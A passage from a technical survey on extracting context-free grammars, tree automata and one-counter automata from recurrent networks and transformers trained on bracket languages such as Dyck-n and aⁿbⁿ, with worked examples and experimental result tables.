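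One series can contain both kinds of growth. For the GRU trained on Dyck-3, the usual search for counterexamples introduced new ways of nesting brackets one at a time, and after 128 seconds L* had reached a 26-state DFA. The next DFA had 47 states and accepted `[([a]])`, in which the brackets cross. The GRU also accepted this string.

### Patterns and join states

Yellin and Weiss developed an algorithm that looks for repeated pieces, which they call patterns, in such a series and turns them into a grammar. A pattern is a DFA with a single exit state in place of its accepting states. In a circular pattern, the start and the exit are the same state. In a non-circular pattern, they differ, no transition leaves the exit, and no path leads back to the start.

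Two non-circular patterns can combine in two ways. Serial composition merges the exit of one pattern with the start of the other, so the result accepts a string from the first followed by a string from the second. Circular composition does the same and also merges the second pattern's exit with the first pattern's start, so the result accepts any number of repetitions. With one pattern that accepts `a` and another that accepts `b`, the two compositions are:

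```
serial:     s –a→ j –b→ x      accepts ab
circular:   s –a→ j –b→ s      accepts the empty string, ab, abab, …
```

The join state, j, is where one pattern ends and the other begins. Anything a later step attaches at j comes after the `a` and before its matching `b`, which is how a finite automaton can be extended to handle deeper nesting.

A pattern rule set consists of patterns and rules for attaching them. There are three kinds of rule, which Yellin and Weiss number 1 to 3:

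- A starting rule supplies the first DFA. If its pattern is circular, the rule can also attach it to the start state of a later DFA. Dyck-2 needs this because either type of bracket can open a string.
- A loop rule attaches a circular pattern at the join state of a composite pattern. The string can go around the loop any number of times before it continues into the second half of the composite pattern.
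- An insertion rule attaches a non-circular pattern at the join state. Merging the new pattern's exit with the join state would create a loop, so the rule instead gives the exit copies of the transitions that lead from the join state into the second half. The string can then pass through the inserted pattern only once.

Loop and insertion rules apply only to copies of patterns that earlier steps have made available for extension. The join state must also not already have a transition for any symbol that can begin the new pattern, since two transitions from that state on the same symbol would make the machine nondeterministic.

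Balanced parentheses need only two rules. The starting rule gives the circular composition of `(` and `)`, which has two states and accepts `()()()`. The loop rule attaches another copy of this pattern at its own join state. Each time this rule extends the deepest copy, the DFA gains one state and one level of depth, as in the LSTM's series.

The rules can generate infinitely many DFAs, and the language of a rule set contains every string that at least one of them accepts.

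### Recovering the rule for aⁿbⁿ

The inference algorithm works backwards from a series of DFAs to the rules that produced it:

1. Take the first DFA as the starting pattern.
2. Trace each DFA and its successor in parallel from their start states. States and transitions in the successor that have no counterpart in the earlier DFA are new.
3. Find the old state from which a new transition leaves. The new pattern starts there.
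4. If a new transition also enters that state, the pattern is circular. Otherwise, look for the new state whose outgoing transitions copy those of the old state. That is the exit. (If an earlier insertion at the same place has already created a suitable exit, the new pattern shares it.)
5. Find the available pattern that has the old state as its join state, and write down the rule that attaches the new pattern there. If no available pattern has this join state yet, find the one that contains the old state in its interior and split it at that point.

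A new pattern that starts at the DFA's start state comes from a starting rule, so the fifth step does not apply to it.

Suppose L* has proposed three DFAs for aⁿbⁿ, which accept the strings up to n = 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Let s₀ to s₃ be the states after zero to three a's, and let r₁ and r₂ be states in which one or two b's are still missing. We omit the reject state.

| DFA | Transitions it adds | Strings it accepts |
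|---|---|---|
| A₁ | s₀ –a→ s₁, s₁ –b→ end | ab |
| A₂ | s₁ –a→ s₂, s₂ –b→ r₁, r₁ –b→ end | ab, aabb |
| A₃ | s₂ –a→ s₃, s₃ –b→ r₂, r₂ –b→ r₁ | ab, aabb, aaabbb |

A₁ supplies the starting pattern, which accepts `ab`.

A₂ has two new states, s₂ and r₁. The new part of the automaton starts at s₁, and no new transition enters s₁, so the pattern is not circular. On b, r₁ goes to the end state, just as s₁ does. This makes r₁ the exit, and its transition to the end state is a copy rather than part of the pattern. The remaining path, s₁ –a→ s₂ –b→ r₁, accepts `ab`, the same as the starting pattern.

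State s₁ lies between the `a` and the `b` of the starting pattern, so the algorithm splits the pattern into `a` and `b`, with s₁ as the join state. It then writes a rule that inserts another `ab` at the join state of `ab`.

A₃ confirms the rule. It adds the states s₃ and r₂, and the new pattern starts at s₂, the join state of the copy inserted in the previous step. On b, r₂ goes to r₁, as s₂ does, so r₂ is the exit. The new pattern again accepts `ab`.

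Yellin and Weiss prove that at most one rule set with nothing superfluous generates a given series, and that the algorithm finds it if it exists. The proof works because no two available patterns in a DFA share a join state, so the place where a new piece begins identifies the pattern it extends.

This guarantee covers only the DFAs in the series. A₁, A₂ and A₃ would also be the first three DFAs for a language that stops at n = 50. The algorithm infers aⁿbⁿ because it assumes the series continues in the same way.

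### From rules to a grammar

Each rule corresponds to a few rewriting rules in a context-free grammar. An insertion rule says that a composite pattern can consist of its first half, the inserted pattern and its second half. For aⁿbⁿ, this gives

```
S → P
P → ab
P → aPb
```

and the string `aaabbb` comes from S → P → aPb → aaPbb → aaabbb. The grammar covers every n, although the three DFAs stopped at n = 3.

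A loop rule needs an extra placeholder that can repeat. For non-empty strings of balanced parentheses, the result is:

```
S → C
C → CC  |  P
P → ()  |  (D)
D → DD  |  P
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. C stands for a sequence of bracket pairs at the outermost level and D for a sequence inside another pair. They generate the same strings here, so one placeholder would be enough. For Dyck-2, the conversion gives 12 rewriting rules with 10 placeholders, while the usual grammar needs only one.

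The extra placeholders are useful if some brackets may not appear inside others. Yellin and Weiss use a language in which round and square brackets must alternate and each pair contains at most one other pair, as in `([()])`. A grammar for it needs separate placeholders for the two types:

```
S → P  |  Q
P → ()  |  (Q)
Q → []  |  [P]
```

### Noise in the series

DFAs extracted from real networks rarely form a perfect series. Some irregularities come from the network's errors and others from L*, which does not have to extend its DFAs one pattern at a time. Yellin and Weiss say that getting a good enough series was a major obstacle, and they made three changes to the algorithm.

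The most important safeguard against noise is a vote threshold. Each pattern gets one vote each time it appears as the piece added between two consecutive DFAs, and the algorithm discards patterns with fewer than two votes before it looks for rules. This works because wrong patterns are fairly random and rarely occur twice. Without a threshold, too much noise got through, and higher thresholds often removed correct patterns. In the aⁿbⁿ example, `ab` gets one vote from A₂ and one from A₃, so three clean DFAs are just enough.

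L* may also apply several rules in one step. If the new pieces start at different old states and do not overlap, the algorithm handles them separately. If one new piece is attached to another, it is not always possible to determine which rule was applied first. Yellin and Weiss solved one common case, which occurs with brackets that may contain letters. L* may add a bracket pair together with a loop for the letters, and the algorithm at first treats the two as a single pattern. If a later DFA has a new piece attached at the state with the loop, the algorithm treats that state as a join state and splits the earlier addition into two rules.

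The third change is to infer the starting rules last, because the first few DFAs reflect only very short strings and their structure is often completely wrong. After processing the series, the algorithm checks which of the accepted patterns begin at the start state of the last DFA. This method misses any starting pattern that never appears as an insertion elsewhere.

### Results on fifteen languages

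Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages. For each language, they drew 10,000 strings from a grammar with probabilities attached to its rules. They then trained a two-layer LSTM with a hidden size of 10 to predict the next symbol, and ran L* for up to 1,000 seconds.

L* requires yes-or-no answers, so they counted a string as accepted if the network gave every symbol in it, and the end marker after it, a probability above a fixed threshold. A threshold on the probability of the whole string would not work, because that probability shrinks as strings get longer. Changing the threshold can change which strings count as accepted, and therefore the extracted language.

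In the table, XⁿYⁿ means n strings of type X followed by n strings of type Y. The votes are the lowest and highest totals among the patterns the algorithm kept.

| | Language | DFAs | Votes | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | aⁿbⁿ | 18 | 16–16 | correct |
| L2 | XⁿYⁿ, X = a or b, Y = c or d | 16 | 14–14 | correct |
| L3 | XⁿYⁿ, X = ab or cd, Y = ef or gh | 14 | 2–4 | wrong |
| L4 | XⁿYⁿ, X = ab, Y = cd | 8 | 5–5 | correct |
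| L5 | XⁿYⁿ, X = abc, Y = def | 10 | 7–7 | correct |
| L6 | XⁿYⁿ, X = ab or c, Y = de or f | 22 | 3–16 | wrong |
| L7 | Dyck-2 | 24 | 11–11 | correct |
| L8 | Dyck-3 | 22 | 2–9 | partly correct |
| L9 | Dyck-4 | 30 | 5–8 | correct |
| L10 | Dyck-1 with abcde and vwxyz as brackets | 6 | 3–3 | correct |
| L11 | Dyck-1, opening with ab or c, closing with de or f | 24 | 5–12 | wrong |
| L12 | Alternating round and square brackets | 28 | 13–13 | correct |
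| L13 | Dyck-1 with a, b and c anywhere | 9 | 2–2 | correct |
| L14 | Dyck-2 with a, b and c anywhere | 17 | 5–7 | correct |
| L15 | Dyck-1 with d and abc anywhere | 13 | 3–6 | wrong |

Ten grammars were correct, one was partly correct and four were wrong. Each result comes from one network and one series of DFAs, so some results might have differed with another training run. The algorithm inferred a correct grammar for Dyck-4 but not for Dyck-3, which suggests that chance affected the results.

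Some of the successes needed little evidence. The two patterns for Dyck-2 received 11 votes each, so 22 insertions were enough to find a single grammar that covers every depth. Building a DFA for all Dyck-2 strings up to depth four would take about 30 insertions.

Three of the four failures, L3, L6 and L11, have the same cause. Their patterns contain alternatives, at least one of which is longer than a single symbol, and L* added the alternatives in different steps. In the series for L3, the seventh DFA included `ef` but not `gh`, which the next DFA added. The algorithm could not combine the two steps into one rule. L2's alternatives are all single symbols, and L* may have added them in the same step because it tests every single-symbol continuation of a prefix together. The series for L3 was also affected by one very long counterexample, which added almost 30 states in a single step.

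These failures result from the order in which L* builds its DFAs, so they are faults of the extraction method and do not show that the networks had learned the wrong languages. Methods that learn a grammar directly from the network's outputs, such as the one in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021), do not need a series of DFAs.

The failure on L15 is harder to explain. Strings in L15 may contain `d` anywhere, but the extracted DFAs always required exactly one `d` between each pair of brackets. The inferred grammar had the same requirement. Other incorrect DFAs in the series also led to patterns with unbalanced brackets. Yellin and Weiss attribute the failure to noise in the network but do not know why the `d` became compulsory. Running the network on a few strings without a `d` would show whether the network or L* was responsible.

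The partial failure on Dyck-3 shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. With three types of bracket, there are nine ways to put one pair directly inside another, and some did not appear often enough for the algorithm to learn them. One wrong pattern, however, appeared twice and led to a wrong rule. Raising the threshold to three votes removed that rule, but it would also have ruled out the correct grammar for L13, whose only pattern had two votes.

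Yellin and Weiss suggest training several networks on each language and keeping the rules that many of the resulting series share. This could filter out errors specific to one network and supply rules that a single series misses.

Yellin and Weiss counted a grammar as correct if it matched the target language, which they judged by inspection. They do not expect the network to match the grammar at every depth. Their stated aim is a grammar that explains what the network has learned and extends it to strings of any depth, including those on which the network fails. They suggest that such a grammar could help the network classify deeply nested strings. However, the grammar may not describe the network's own behavior at those depths.

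### Languages outside the rules

Pattern rule sets can express all the Dyck languages, including generalised versions in which each bracket is a string from some regular language. They can also express languages that restrict which brackets may appear inside which others, such as L12. Every rule set converts to a context-free grammar, but some context-free languages have no rule set.

One of these is aⁿxbⁿ, which is aⁿbⁿ with a marker in the middle. Suppose the series starts with `axb`. An insertion has to split this string at a join state, either before or after the `x`. If the split comes after the `x`, every longer string still begins with `ax`, so no more a's can come before the marker. If it comes before the `x`, every longer string still ends with `xb`, so only one b can follow the marker. Starting with a longer string such as `aaxbb` leads to the same problem.

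The rules can express a language that contains both aⁿbⁿ and aⁿxbⁿ. The series then starts from `ab`, and `x` is an optional insertion at the join state. The limitation therefore depends on whether every intermediate DFA can accept shorter strings without the marker. It has little to do with how much memory the language requires, since a single counter is enough for both languages.

Pattern rules cannot express palindromes either. Palindromes with a marker in the middle fail for the same reason as aⁿxbⁿ. Without a marker, the natural rules for palindromes of 0s and 1s would insert `00` or `11` in the middle of either pattern. But the join state of `00` already has a transition on 0, so inserting another `00` there would make the DFA non-deterministic. Yellin and Weiss suspect that the same obstacle excludes all context-free languages that no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise.

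The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is not context-free, so no pattern rule set can express it. Its DFAs would still form a regular series, but each step would add a larger piece than the last. Each increase in n adds two states to the DFA for aⁿbⁿ. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the step from n − 1 to n adds n + 1 states, one for aⁿ and one for each prefix from aⁿb to aⁿbⁿ, because the DFA has to track how many c's must follow while it is still counting b's. A person could recognise this series, and two counters would be enough to describe it, but the algorithm looks for a pattern of fixed size and would not find one.

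## Learning counter automata and pushdown grammars by querying the network

Three of the four grammars that Yellin and Weiss inferred incorrectly were wrong because of the order in which L* added states to its DFAs. A learner that proposes grammars or counter automata from the start avoids this problem. Like L*, it uses a network's answers about individual strings, but every machine it proposes can already cover strings of any length. However, it needs more information than L* does. Learners for visibly pushdown grammars usually need a list of the symbols that push and pop, and one learner for one-counter automata needs the counter's value after a given prefix.

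### Nested strings as trees

If you know which symbols push, which pop and which are neutral, you can work out how a string nests without knowing anything else about the language. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues use this fact in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). They turn each balanced string into a tree, using three rules:

```
φ(empty string)  =  □
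φ(c w)           =  c( φ(w) )                  c is neutral
φ(a w₁ b w₂)     =  a( φ(w₁), b( φ(w₂) ) )     a pushes, b is the pop that matches it
```

Take `aabb`, where a pushes and b pops. The first a matches the last b, with `ab` between them and nothing after them, so the tree is a(φ(ab), b(□)). Encoding `ab` in the same way gives a(□, b(□)), and the whole tree is a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)):

```
        a
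       / \
      a   b
     / \   \
    □   b   □
        |
        □
```

Each push symbol has two branches. The left branch holds whatever is between the symbol and its matching symbol. The right branch starts with the matching symbol and continues with whatever follows it. Reading the labels from the top down, left branch first, gives back `aabb`.

A tree automaton processes such a tree from the leaves up. It gives every leaf a state, then gives each node a state that depends on the node's label and the states of its children. It accepts the tree if the root ends up in an accepting state. Two states are enough for Dyck-1, with q for a balanced string and p for a closing bracket followed by a balanced string:

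```
□        →  q
b(q)     →  p
a(q, p)  →  q
```

Any other combination leads to a reject state, and q is the accepting state. On the tree for `aabb`, the leaves get q and both b's get p. The inner a then has children in q and p, so it gets q, and so does the outer a.

These rules work at every depth, whereas a DFA for brackets nested up to d deep needs d + 2 states. The tree automaton can be this small, and needs no stack, because the shape of the tree already records which brackets belong together. Extracting such an automaton from a network therefore does not show that the network contains a stack.

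The rules also translate into a grammar. The leaf rule becomes S → ε. Substituting b(q) for p in the last rule gives a(q, b(q)) → q, which becomes S → aSbS. With round brackets in place of a and b, these two productions form the usual grammar for Dyck-1.

The language aⁿbⁿ requires one more state, because strings like `abab` are balanced but do not belong to it:

```
□        →  e
b(e)     →  p
a(e, p)  →  s
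a(s, p)  →  s        accept in s
```

In the tree for `abab`, the second `ab` is below the first b and gets the state s. No rule covers b(s), so the automaton rejects the string. Replacing the rule a(e, p) → s with x(e) → m and a(m, p) → s gives an automaton for aⁿxbⁿ, a language that pattern rule sets cannot express.

A visibly pushdown grammar cannot describe aⁿbaⁿ, because the letter a would have to push before the b and pop after it, and the grammar does not allow one letter to do both. Palindromes are excluded for the same reason, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ is excluded because it is not context-free.

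### L* on trees

In a conference tutorial, Weiss (2021) traces the method to older work on trees. Rajeev Alur and P. Madhusudan (2004) connected regular sets of trees with visibly pushdown automata, and Yasubumi Sakakibara (1992) and Frank Drewes and Johanna Högberg (2007) worked on learning these sets.

The learner keeps a table, as in L*, but each row stands for a tree instead of a prefix, and each column stands for a context (a tree with a gap in it) instead of a suffix. To fill in a cell, the learner puts the row's tree into the column's gap, reads off the resulting string and checks whether the network accepts it. Some trees don't encode any string, such as a(□, □), where the a has no partner. Barbot and colleagues' method enters "no" for these trees without running the network.

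Here is part of the table for Dyck-1, with • as the gap:

| Tree | In the context • | In the context a(□, •) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ | yes (the empty string) | no | q |
| b(□) | no | yes (`ab`) | p |
| a(□, b(□)) | yes (`ab`) | no | q |
| a(□, □) | no | no | reject |

The trees for the empty string and for `ab` have identical rows, so they share a state. Once the table is closed and consistent, it defines a tree automaton, which the learner submits as an equivalence query.

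### Searching for counterexamples

Barbot and colleagues answered equivalence queries by combining random sampling with A* search, which always extends the most promising candidate. Their search used the recurrent network's internal state. They tested the method on networks from earlier studies and described the results as good but preliminary. They had not compared it with algorithms that learn visibly pushdown automata directly, without trees. They thought those algorithms might need fewer queries for some languages because the machine they learn can be smaller.

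An overlapping group of researchers describes a similar search in more detail. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, start from the empty string and extend strings by one symbol at a time. They give each string w the score

```
f(w) = 1 / |output(w) − 0.5|
```

and extend the strings with the highest scores first. The network accepts a string if its output is above 0.5. An output of 0.52 therefore scores 50, and an output of 0.9 scores only 2.5. The idea is that strings close to the threshold may lead to strings that the network accepts.

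Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this search with two simpler ways of choosing test strings. They used LSTMs trained on randomly generated regular languages, and the learner built DFAs. They wanted to find strings that a network accepts but a given specification forbids.

| Source of the test strings | Mistakes found | Average time | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 94 | 89 s | 14,647 |
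| Strings sampled with the help of the proposed DFA | 109 | 38 s | 12,857 |
| Search guided by the network's output | 30 | 177 s | 34,260 |

The guided search did worst on every measure, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute to the scoring function. An output near 0.5 means that the network only narrowly accepts or rejects a string, but the proposed DFA may still classify that string correctly. The result may not hold for bracket languages, where random strings are rarely balanced. Still, it gives little reason to think that access to a network's internals makes counterexamples easier to find.

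### Sampling trees instead

da Silva and Yovine, who presented their paper as work in progress in October 2026, drop the search and rely on random sampling alone. The learner then needs only the network's accept-or-reject answers, so the method also works on transformers. Their code is also the first public implementation of Barbot and colleagues' method.

They sample trees rather than strings. For the i-th equivalence query, the number of trees is

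```
n(i) = (1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2 )
```

where ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ is the acceptable risk of missing a higher one. If the proposed automaton is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all trees, the chance that n random trees all miss the errors is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, and so below e^(−εn). With n(i) trees, that chance is at most δ/2ⁱ. Added up over all equivalence queries, the risk stays below δ.

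With ε = δ = 0.05, the first query requires a sample of 74 trees and the second requires 88. Lowering both values to 0.005 increases the first query's sample to 1,199 trees.

The guarantee covers randomly drawn trees, many of which do not encode a balanced string. If half of them do, a grammar that is wrong on almost a tenth of the balanced strings can still meet a 5% error limit if it makes no errors on the other half. The sampled trees are also small; da Silva and Yovine limited their depth to 5 for the transformer described below. A string nested d deep needs a tree with at least d a's and a b on one branch, so no sampled tree encodes a string nested more than four deep. The claim that the extracted grammar describes the network at greater depths depends on the assumption that the network behaves the same way there.

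### Unbalanced strings that the network accepts

Barbot and colleagues' rule of entering "no" for badly formed trees works well if the network accepts only balanced strings. If it also accepts some unbalanced ones, the learner never finds out. To measure this, da Silva and Yovine divide all trees into three classes:

| Class | Example | String | Original rule | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
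| A: the tree encodes a balanced string | a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)) | `aabb` | ask the network | ask the network |
| B: the tree is badly formed, but its string is balanced | a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) | `aabb` | no | no |
| C: the string is unbalanced | a(a(□, b(□)), □) | `aab` | no | ask the network |

The hybrid rule queries the network about trees in classes A and C and answers "no" for those in class B. Answering "no" for class B loses no information, because every balanced string also has a properly formed tree in class A. Querying the network about class B trees too would record the same answer several times and make the learner separate states unnecessarily. The rule queries class C trees because no other tree can supply their answers.

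The hybrid rule is also the reason for sampling trees rather than strings. Several trees can give the same unbalanced string, and there is no standard way to choose among them.

da Silva and Yovine also built a detector that leaves the original learner unchanged. Whenever the learner considers a class C tree, the detector runs the network on the string and records the answer, but the learner still receives "no". One accepted string is enough to show that the network's language is not the language of any visibly pushdown grammar with those push and pop symbols, because they define these grammars as generating only balanced strings. Finding no such string proves much less, since the learner's own path determines which strings the detector tries.

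They first ran both versions on the 15 visibly pushdown languages from Barbot and colleagues' study, using exact definitions of the languages rather than trained networks. The two versions made the same 30,655 queries and produced automata of the same size, with one to four states. Of these queries, 24,228 were about unbalanced strings, all of which the targets correctly rejected.

They then built two artificial targets that accept unbalanced strings. One accepts Dyck-1 strings, with or without an extra `)` in front. The original learner considered 708 unbalanced strings for this target, and the detector found that the target accepted 134 of them. With the hybrid rule, the learner considered 8,576 unbalanced strings, of which the target accepted 1,777. Every accepted string had too many closing brackets, which correctly points to the extra `)`.

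The other artificial target accepts every string over `(`, `)` and `a`. The original learner extracted a three-rule grammar from it that generates all balanced strings, with a's allowed anywhere. A reader who saw only the grammar would wrongly conclude that the target checks whether brackets balance.

This matters most for Dyck-1. A string of round brackets belongs to Dyck-1 exactly when it is balanced, and the original rule uses the network's output only for balanced strings. A network that accepts every string therefore leads to the same grammar as a perfect one. For other languages, the learner relies more on the network's output. The encoding for Dyck-2 allows `(` to pair with either `)` or `]`, so the learner must infer from that output that `(]` is wrong. For aⁿbⁿ, it must infer that `abab` is wrong.

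The last experiment used a transformer that Matías Molinolo De Ferrari had trained on Dyck-1. It is bidirectional, so each position can use the symbols both before and after it.

| | Original rule | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| Queries on unbalanced strings | 78 | 12,001 |
| Of these, accepted by the transformer | 33 | 9,535 |
| States in the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
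| Rules in the grammar | 2 | 259 |

With the original rule, the learner produced exactly the two-rule grammar for Dyck-1. The hybrid run produced a grammar with 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicates, which agreed with the two-rule grammar on all the balanced strings in the comparison sample. This suggests that the transformer accepts balanced strings. But it also accepts many unbalanced ones, of which 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

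The transformer accepted 79% of the unbalanced strings in the hybrid run, but this is not an estimate of its error rate. Each accepted string leads the learner to query related ones, so the queries concentrate where the transformer makes mistakes. The 9,535 strings also may not all be different. Several trees can read as the same string (five read as `aab`), so a single mistake can count several times. The safest conclusion is that the transformer has not learned Dyck-1, even though the two-rule grammar suggests that it has.

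The hybrid rule does not yet produce a readable description of these mistakes. The 53-state automaton includes them, but the conversion to a grammar keeps only its behavior on balanced strings. da Silva and Yovine note that shrinking the grammar is hard because visibly pushdown languages, unlike regular ones, do not generally have a unique smallest automaton.

They also tested a causal version of the transformer, in which each position uses only the symbols up to that point. It rejected every non-empty string in their sample, and both rules correctly produced a one-state automaton.

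### One-counter automata

A one-counter automaton can recognise aⁿbaⁿ, because the same letter may raise the counter in one state and lower it in another. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet, 2021) gives an algorithm for learning such machines. The counter changes by at most 1 per symbol and never goes below zero. The machine accepts if it ends in an accepting state with the counter at zero.

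For aⁿbaⁿ, here with n = 0 allowed, it needs two states and a reject state:

| State | Symbol | If the counter is 0 | If the counter is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | a | stay, counter +1 | stay, counter +1 |
| q₀ | b | go to q₁ | go to q₁ |
| q₁ | a | reject | stay, counter −1 |
| q₁ | b | reject | reject |

The algorithm builds on an earlier one by Daniel Neider and Christof Löding for visibly one-counter automata, in which the input symbol alone determines how the counter changes. The learner sets a limit ℓ on the counter and uses L* to learn a DFA for the strings whose count never goes above ℓ. It then sorts the DFA's states into levels by counter value and looks for a group of levels that repeats. If it finds one, it builds a one-counter automaton in which the repetition continues forever and submits it as an equivalence query. If every candidate fails, it raises ℓ and tries again.

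For aⁿbaⁿ, each level has two live states, one for strings that have not reached the b and one for strings that have. A DFA with a limit of ℓ = 2 has six live states:

```
level 0:   ε    –a→ a        ε  –b→ b
level 1:   a    –a→ aa       a  –b→ ab       ab  –a→ b
level 2:   aa   –b→ aab      aab –a→ ab
```

Each state is named after the shortest string that leads to it. Every level above 0 has the same structure, except that the limit cuts off the step from level 2 to level 3. Repeating the level-1 pattern forever gives the automaton in the table.

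Like Yellin and Weiss's algorithm, this one searches for repetition in growing DFAs, but it has a stronger guarantee. For every language that a one-counter automaton accepts, the infinite graph of levels eventually repeats, so the algorithm always finds the repetition if the limit is large enough.

### Counter-value queries

To sort states into levels, the learner has to know the count. For a visibly one-counter automaton, it can add up the contributions of the symbols. For aⁿbaⁿ it can't, because an a may mean +1 or −1. Bruyère and colleagues therefore allow four kinds of query:

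- Membership: is the string w in the language?
- Counter value: what does the counter hold after the prefix w?
- Partial equivalence: does this DFA accept exactly those strings of the language whose count never goes above ℓ?
- Equivalence: does this one-counter automaton accept the language?

For example, a counter-value query for `aaba` returns 1, because the two a's before the b raise the counter to 2 and the a after it lowers the counter by one. The learner may need the counter value of every prefix to decide whether a string stays within the limit.

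The learner may query the count of a prefix only if the prefix can be extended to an accepted string. At first it often has not yet found such an extension, so it marks the count as unknown. When it later finds an accepted string that begins with the prefix, it replaces the mark with the count.

This change can make ordinary L* loop forever. In an example from Bruyère and colleagues, the row for `abb` looks new because its count is unknown. Once `abb` is added to the table, its count is known and its row matches an older one, but now `abbb` has an unknown count and looks new, and the process repeats with ever more b's. Bruyère and colleagues prevent the loop by adding a second set of suffixes, for which the table records only whether a string is accepted.

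The algorithm by Bruyère and colleagues always finds a correct automaton, but in the worst case its running time and the number of membership and counter-value queries grow exponentially with the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. The number of equivalence queries grows only polynomially. They tested the algorithm on random automata and on a program that checks whether JSON documents follow a given format. Later algorithms, from 2024 and 2025, made first the number of queries and then the running time polynomial.

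### An LSTM cell as the source of counter values

Bruyère and colleagues call the system that answers their queries a grey box, because the learner can run it and read its counter but has no access to its states. An LSTM with a known counting cell fits this description. To answer a counter-value query, one could run the network on the prefix, divide the cell's value by its step size and round. In the invented LSTM from the earlier counter-reading example, the step size is 0.70 and the cell holds 0.71 after `aab`, so the answer is 1.

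Running the network would also answer membership queries, and random sampling could replace both kinds of equivalence query. The learner would infer the control states from the network's outputs, without anyone having to cluster the other cells. That could help with larger networks, where the phase of the string may be spread over many cells.

The learner's restriction to prefixes of accepted strings would also help. After `abb`, the cell may hold −1, a value the automaton's counter can never take. But no string in aⁿbⁿ starts with `abb`, so the learner would query that value only if the network wrongly accepted a string starting with `abb`.

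Drift would cause more trouble. In the invented LSTM, the count after aⁿbⁿ rounds to 1 instead of 0 once n passes 50. The learner would receive answers that no small one-counter automaton can produce, and would probably keep adding states to fit them, as L* does with a network's irregular mistakes. Keeping the count limit ℓ well below the point of failure would help with aⁿbⁿ. For Dyck-1, the test strings would also need a length limit, because drift builds up even over a long string that never nests deeply.

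A cell can also count reliably but in a way the automaton does not allow. In the LSTM that Grant and colleagues studied, a single symbol moved the count by two steps, so one would have to correct for this before answering the queries. Some networks may also end correct strings at a nonzero cell value, which one would have to subtract first. An LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ or Shuffle-6 needs several counters, so a one-counter learner cannot handle it.

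### What the user has to supply

*V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) adapts L* to learn visibly pushdown languages. It infers the nesting from sample inputs, such as JSON or XML files, so the user does not have to specify which symbols push and pop. As da Silva and Yovine note, the result still describes only balanced strings.

Muškardin and Burgstaller's *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) presents PAPNI, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of labelled strings instead of making queries. The user must list the push and pop symbols. The paper's running example has 11 strings of round brackets. It labels `()` and `(())` as correct and the other nine, including `()()` and `(()`, as incorrect, which fits aⁿbⁿ written with brackets. One could apply PAPNI to a network by letting the network label the strings. That would suit a network that is slow or compute-intensive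 to run, although the result would then depend heavily on the choice of strings.

| Learner | What the user supplies | What it needs during learning | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellin and Weiss | the alphabet | accept-or-reject answers and state vectors | context-free grammar |
| Barbot and colleagues | push and pop symbols | accept-or-reject answers and the recurrent state | visibly pushdown grammar |
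| da Silva and Yovine | push and pop symbols | accept-or-reject answers | visibly pushdown grammar and tree automaton |
| *V-Star* | sample inputs | accept-or-reject answers | visibly pushdown grammar |
| Muškardin and Burgstaller | push and pop symbols, labelled strings | nothing more | visibly pushdown automaton |
| Bruyère and colleagues | a way to read the counter | accept-or-reject answers and counter values | one-counter automaton |

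The user can often detect wrong information. If both a and b are listed as neutral when the network has learned aⁿbⁿ, every tree is a single chain of symbols, and the tree automaton becomes an ordinary DFA that reads the string from right to left. The learner would then produce the familiar series of growing automata instead of settling on four rules. The user would notice a badly chosen LSTM cell even sooner. If the cell counts the length of the input, its value after an accepted string aⁿbⁿ is 2n, but a one-counter automaton of this kind can accept only when its counter is zero.

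## Looking for a stack in recurrent networks trained on nested brackets

A grammar inferred from a network's answers does not show how the network keeps track of open brackets. To recognize Dyck-2, the network has to store their types and order, as a stack does.

Showing that a plain recurrent network contains a stack requires locating an entry for each open bracket in its state, then confirming that changing an entry changes the closing bracket the network later predicts. None of the LSTM experiments below went that far. The closest reports concern simple recurrent networks. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (Sennhauser and Berwick, 2018) cites three earlier studies in which such networks, trained on copying and palindrome tasks, learned a code similar to a binary expansion of the input. This amounts to a stack stored in the digits of a number, so each new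 entry requires more precision.

### Plain LSTMs on Dyck-2

Suzgun and colleagues trained ten LSTMs with four units each on 10,000 Dyck-2 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. After each symbol, the network had to predict every bracket that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if all the predictions were right. They also trained LSTMs of the same size on Shuffle-2, using strings from the same Dyck-2 grammar. Only the correct answers differed between the two tasks, so the comparison isolates the effect of having to remember bracket order.

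| Task | Median, 2–50 symbols | Best, 2–50 symbols | Median, 52–100 symbols | Best, 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-2 | 100% | 100% | 99.35% | 99.98% |
| Dyck-2 | 31.29% | 48.24% | 0.20% | 1.46% |

Suzgun and colleagues concluded from plots of one Dyck-2 network's states that it was attempting a complex form of counting, without success. They judged this by eye and did not work out what the network was counting. A faulty stack whose entries share the same few cells might produce similar curves, so the plots are weak evidence for either counting or a stack.

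Part of the failure came from the training. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, trained LSTMs on the same task and range of lengths but tried about 56 combinations of settings. The five best averaged 99.5% on new strings of up to 50 symbols and 75.1% on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. LSTMs with only eight units also generalised to new strings of up to 50 symbols.

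Bhattamishra and colleagues also generated every string of up to 10 symbols that one trained LSTM's predictions allowed. They got exactly the 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of those lengths, counting the empty string.

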